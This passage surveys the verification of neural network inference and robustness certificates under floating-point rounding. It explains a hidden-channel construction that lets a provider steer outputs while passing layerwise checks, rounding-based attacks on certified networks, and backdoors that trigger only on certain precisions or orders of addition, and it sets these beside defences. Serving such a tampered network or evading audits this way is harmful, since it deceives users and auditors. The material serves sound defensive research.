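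In GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, the error grew by about 5% per layer. The bound predicts close to this rate from Wang's measured amplification of 1.05, so it was not loose here. The error stayed below 0.004 because the amplification was mild, compounding to a factor of only about 1.8 over 12 layers (1.05¹²).

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a verifier that uses fixed-point numbers. Rounding errors could grow exponentially if every layer amplified them greatly, but some layers shrink them, which offsets the growth in others. In every test, the verifier reached the same verdict as an ordinary one.

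These measurements don't show how much the later layers would amplify an error chosen by an attacker, because the errors in these experiments weren't chosen to do harm.

### Zamir's counterexample

A layer-by-layer checker recomputes each layer from the provider's claimed activations, as AFTUNE does for blocks of layers. Here it accepts if every recomputed entry is within a tolerance δ of the provider's result. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a scheme of this type and acknowledges that the scheme doesn't catch deviations within the tolerance.

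Zamir (2026), in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, proves that such checks can all pass while the provider chooses the final output. The proof starts with any network of k layers that uses ReLU in its hidden layers and has a linear last layer. No output is larger than R in magnitude. The designer then adds a hidden channel:

1. For each output, add two neurons, t⁺ and t⁻, to every hidden layer. One will raise the output and the other will lower it, because a ReLU neuron can't hold a negative value.
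2. In layer 1, give the new neurons weights of zero, so that their correct value is always 0.
3. In each later hidden layer, multiply the previous layer's t⁺ and t⁻ by a number g greater than 1. In an honest run they stay at 0.
4. In the last layer, add M(t⁺ − t⁻) to the output, with M = 2R/(δgᵏ⁻²).

The new network gives exactly the same answers as the old one because its last layer only adds zero. Suppose a dishonest provider wants to change an output by Δ. The original output and the target both lie between −R and R, so |Δ| ≤ 2R. To raise the output, the provider reports t⁺ = Δ/(Mgᵏ⁻²) instead of 0 after layer 1. Since Mgᵏ⁻² = 2R/δ, this value is at most δ, so the checker accepts it.

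The provider then computes every other layer correctly. The hidden layers multiply the false value by gᵏ⁻² and the last layer multiplies it by M, which adds exactly Δ to the output. To lower an output, the provider uses t⁻ in the same way.

Zamir gives an example with R = 20, δ = 0.001, g = 2 and k = 20, for which M is about 0.15. The table shows the case of a provider who wants to raise one logit from 5 to 12.

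| Stage | Value of t⁺ | Error at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 0.000175 | 0.000175 |
| After layer 2 | 0.00035 | 0 |
| After layer 10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| After layer 19 | 45.9 | 0 |
| Contribution to the output | 7 | 0 |

The provider used less than a fifth of the tolerance, and only at one layer. A tighter tolerance doesn't help much in a deep network, because the designer can compensate with more doublings. With 36 layers and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, M is only about 0.002.

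### What the counterexample leaves open

The theorem shows that, in general, correctness to within δ at every layer doesn't guarantee a nearly correct output. Such a guarantee requires assumptions about the network's weights or a way to track how errors grow from layer to layer. Zamir notes that the counterexample doesn't contradict a protocol by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, which tracks this growth.

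The threat is realistic if the company that designs the model also runs it, because the company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the altered network before anyone checks an answer. The altered network passes every benchmark that the original would pass, and every later check confirms that the company used the weights it promised. Zamir therefore argues that a verification scheme shouldn't assume the network is natural.

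The theorem doesn't show that a provider could steer an ordinary trained network, which has no such channel. In the FP32 tests of TAO and AFTUNE, PGD found no attack on ordinary networks within the range of honest differences. The proof also doesn't cover attention or normalisation, which transformers use throughout.

An auditor who can read the weights could look for neurons that are zero on every input. The choice of tolerance also matters. Zamir's checker allows the same error δ in every entry, whereas a bound derived from floating-point theory depends on the sizes of the terms in each sum. All the terms in the hidden channel are zero, so that bound would allow no error there. A designer could probably get around this by making each channel neuron subtract two large equal amounts, which gives zero in exact arithmetic but raises the rounding error the bound allows. A single limit on the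 total size of the error, such as AFTUNE's, would allow error in the hidden channel even without this change.

### When the machine's own rounding supplies the error

Ordinary rounding can also break a robustness guarantee, even if no one reports false activations. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so an attacker only has to find an image close enough to the decision boundary for rounding to change the deployed network's answer.

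Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this with MIPVerify, an exact solver. Their search has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the solver only just certifies it. Making it darker still, by a factor of less than 10⁻⁷, would lose the certificate.
2. Ask the solver for the permitted change that brings the logit margin closest to zero.
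3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that image, and keep those that lower the margin on the real network.

The last step works because tiny changes to the input alter the rounding errors almost at random. Jia and Rinard tested five implementations of the same type of network on 32 images of digits and 32 small colour photographs.

| Implementation of the convolutional layers | Digits broken, out of 32 | Photographs broken, out of 32 |
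|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN implicit multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of which used Winograd, a faster method with larger rounding errors. In 18 cases, the image from step 2 already broke the guarantee without any random changes. Many of the searches that failed did so because the solver ran out of time before it got close enough to the boundary.

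The certified images in this attack were artificial because Jia and Rinard had adjusted the brightness to bring them close to the boundary. Jin and colleagues avoided this limitation by using unaltered test images in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, the earlier example of rounding errors inside a certified radius. They found the smallest change that made the network misclassify each image, then used a verifier to check whether a change of that size was safe. The verifier should never certify these cases, but a mixed-integer solver certified 1,531 of 9,671 on an ordinary digit classifier. β-CROWN, which calculates a conservative lower bound, certified 53 of 2,078 on a much simpler network.

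When Jin and colleagues measured the length of δ with ordinary software, they also broke certificates for 44 of 45 linear digit classifiers, with success rates of up to 23%. When they required a guaranteed upper limit on the true length, they broke certificates for only 11, with success rates of up to 0.16%.

These attacks matter mostly where a guarantee has no slack. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a cautious certifier that requires the margin to exceed the permitted change multiplied by an upper bound on how much the network can amplify it. Although the certifier used exact arithmetic, Murray found false certificates on three image classifiers, but only for permitted changes between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in length. At the standard sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search over the test images found none.

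### Networks designed to exploit rounding

The result changed when Murray altered the weights. In the digit classifier, Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect from the outputs. The additions cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic, but FP32 numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart. A value of 0.40 becomes 1,000,000.40, which the machine stores as 1,000,000.375, and subtracting the million leaves 0.375.

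This increased the rounding error in the outputs about a millionfold, but the classifier's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier didn't account for the change because adding a constant doesn't affect amplification. It still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but Murray found that 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on pictures of clothing and 370 on colour photographs, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images.

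Jia and Rinard had already built a more extreme network to fool CROWN, a conservative verifier that their search had failed to fool on ordinary networks. One of the network's two outputs is a constant 10⁻⁷, and the other is a neuron that in theory always stays at zero. CROWN combines several layers into one before it calculates its bounds, so it rounds differently from the deployed network. It certified that the neuron never activates, but rounding in the deployed network raised the neuron's output above 10⁻⁷ for some inputs and changed the answer. Multiplying both outputs by 10⁷ would give these scores a normal size. As in Zamir's construction, rounding makes a value that should be zero slightly positive, and later layers can make it large.

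Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect which machine they are running on. Their simplest detector is a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. FP32 can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and drops the 1, so the result is 0, while FP64 gives the correct result of 1. The neuron controls a backdoor that changes the network's answers.

With this detector added, a digit classifier designed to misbehave in FP32 classified 98.11% of test images correctly in FP64 and 0.11% in FP32. Another version was accurate in FP32 and failed in FP64. An auditor who tested either version only in the format where it was accurate would miss the failure.

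Other detectors respond to the order of addition. One adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it. In that order, the result is 512. If the machine starts with 2²⁴, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Szász and colleagues tested three networks with such detectors in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batch size 1 or 10. The most easily triggered network malfunctioned in five of them. With PyTorch on a GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% for single images but 98.11% for batches of ten.

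None of the eight environments triggered the network with 512 ones. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should reject it anyway, because nobody can list every order a complex system might use.

They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on 100 test images. All ten missed the backdoors in the precision test and in the network with 512 ones. Six of the ten also missed the backdoor in a network of intermediate difficulty, but all of them caught the one in the most easily triggered network. The verifiers that claimed to allow for rounding did so by following the additions in one particular order. This bounds the exact result but not the result on a machine that adds in another order.

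### Allowing for every rounding error

One response is to account for rounding error in the proof. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. On random linear classifiers, this reduced the success rate of their attack from about 50% to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the certified radius doesn't give the same assurance, because the rounding error depends on the data and on the number of operations. They built a linear classifier that they could still attack after subtracting 0.1.

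Murray's certifier keeps the usual limit on amplification and adds a separate allowance for rounding. The margin must exceed the effect of the permitted change plus the largest effect rounding could have anywhere in the permitted set. A larger amplification limit couldn't replace this allowance, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

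The check takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. It certifies slightly fewer images than a check that ignores rounding, but the loss is larger on the colour photographs. Measuring the model in FP64 before deployment recovers most of that loss. ERAN's GPUPoly, the main alternative, certifies almost nothing on four of five image models in FP32 because its allowance for rounding is so large.

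Murray's theory covers only networks that have no attention and whose activation functions, such as ReLU, cause no rounding. It also assumes that the machine rounds every operation to the nearest value, which tensor cores don't do.

The worst-case error bound for a sum holds for any order of addition, but it can be large. For the detector with 512 ones, it is about 1,026, which covers the gap between 0 and 512. Interval arithmetic in the default order gives exactly 512 and misses the problem, because every step in that order is exact. Szász and colleagues suspect that, in general, the order with the most extreme result cannot be found efficiently.

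### Making every machine compute the same bits

If every machine performs the same operations in the same order with the same rounding, a checker can set its tolerance to zero. Zamir's provider then has to report 0 in the hidden channel and can't steer anything. The batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines produce identical results across batch sizes, but they took about 60% longer in the earlier speed test.

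Ordinary GPU software doesn't always repeat its results. *Seal, Then Sample* reports ten trials, each of which ran the same model on the same input three times. The output tokens differed in 4 of the 20 comparisons with the first run.

Szász and colleagues also favour deterministic systems, because a verifier can then follow the machine's exact order of operations and rounding rules. If the verifier doesn't do this, reproducibility doesn't make a network safe. A network with one of their backdoors would misbehave the same way on every run, and a certificate based on exact arithmetic would still be wrong. But repeated misbehaviour is easier to find in testing, as long as the tests use the same set-up as the deployed system.

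### Proofs over exact integers

Adding integers gives the same total in any order, unless the total overflows. Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If every activation and weight is a multiple of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 then removes the floating-point error, as long as that error is less than 1/512.

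Cryptographic proofs of inference usually work with integers as well. The provider converts the model to integer arithmetic, runs it, and produces a short proof that it followed every step. The customer can check the proof without rerunning the model, and in some systems without learning the weights. If each step allows only one result, the calculation has only one acceptable output.

Such proofs require a lot of computation. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long as a GPU server needs to process the prompt. The table gives the overheads of two others.

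| System | Model | Part of the model proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | GPT-2-small | all 12 layers | about 14 minutes (projected) |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | all 47 chunks | 21 minutes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 7 of 47 chunks | 4.6 minutes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 chunks | 21 minutes, after 13.5 hours of integer inference |

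Proving only a random sample of chunks takes less work than proving all of them, but it is also less likely to catch a false one. In the Llama-2-70B run, two of the five proven chunks were the fixed ones at the input and output, and the other three were sampled from 161 candidates. If one of those candidates were false, the sample would have a 1.9% chance of including it.

The integer model also differs slightly from the model that customers normally use. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the integer version of TinyLlama chose the same top token as the FP32 version at about 85% of 334,705 positions. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 11.94 to 12.95. If a provider serves the floating-point model but proves the integer one, the proof may therefore not match the answer it sent.

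Song avoids this mismatch by proving facts about the floating-point run itself, with a separate rounding limit for each operator. The system rejected no honest results in about 3.8 million test checks, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. It is meant to catch providers who save money by doing less computation. Song explicitly excludes small tampering by a provider who still does the full computation, and a hidden-layer perturbation is this kind of tampering.

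Integer proofs can also contain approximate steps. Normalisation divides by a square root, which is rarely a whole number. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the proof only requires this step's result to be within a set error of the correct value. A provider could therefore choose among several acceptable values each time, much as Zamir's provider chooses within δ. A lookup table with one fixed result per input would also be inexact, but it would leave the provider no choice.

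*Seal, Then Sample* leaves open whether every acceptable value leads to the same output tokens. Proving all the chunks doesn't answer the question, because each proof accepts the same range of values.
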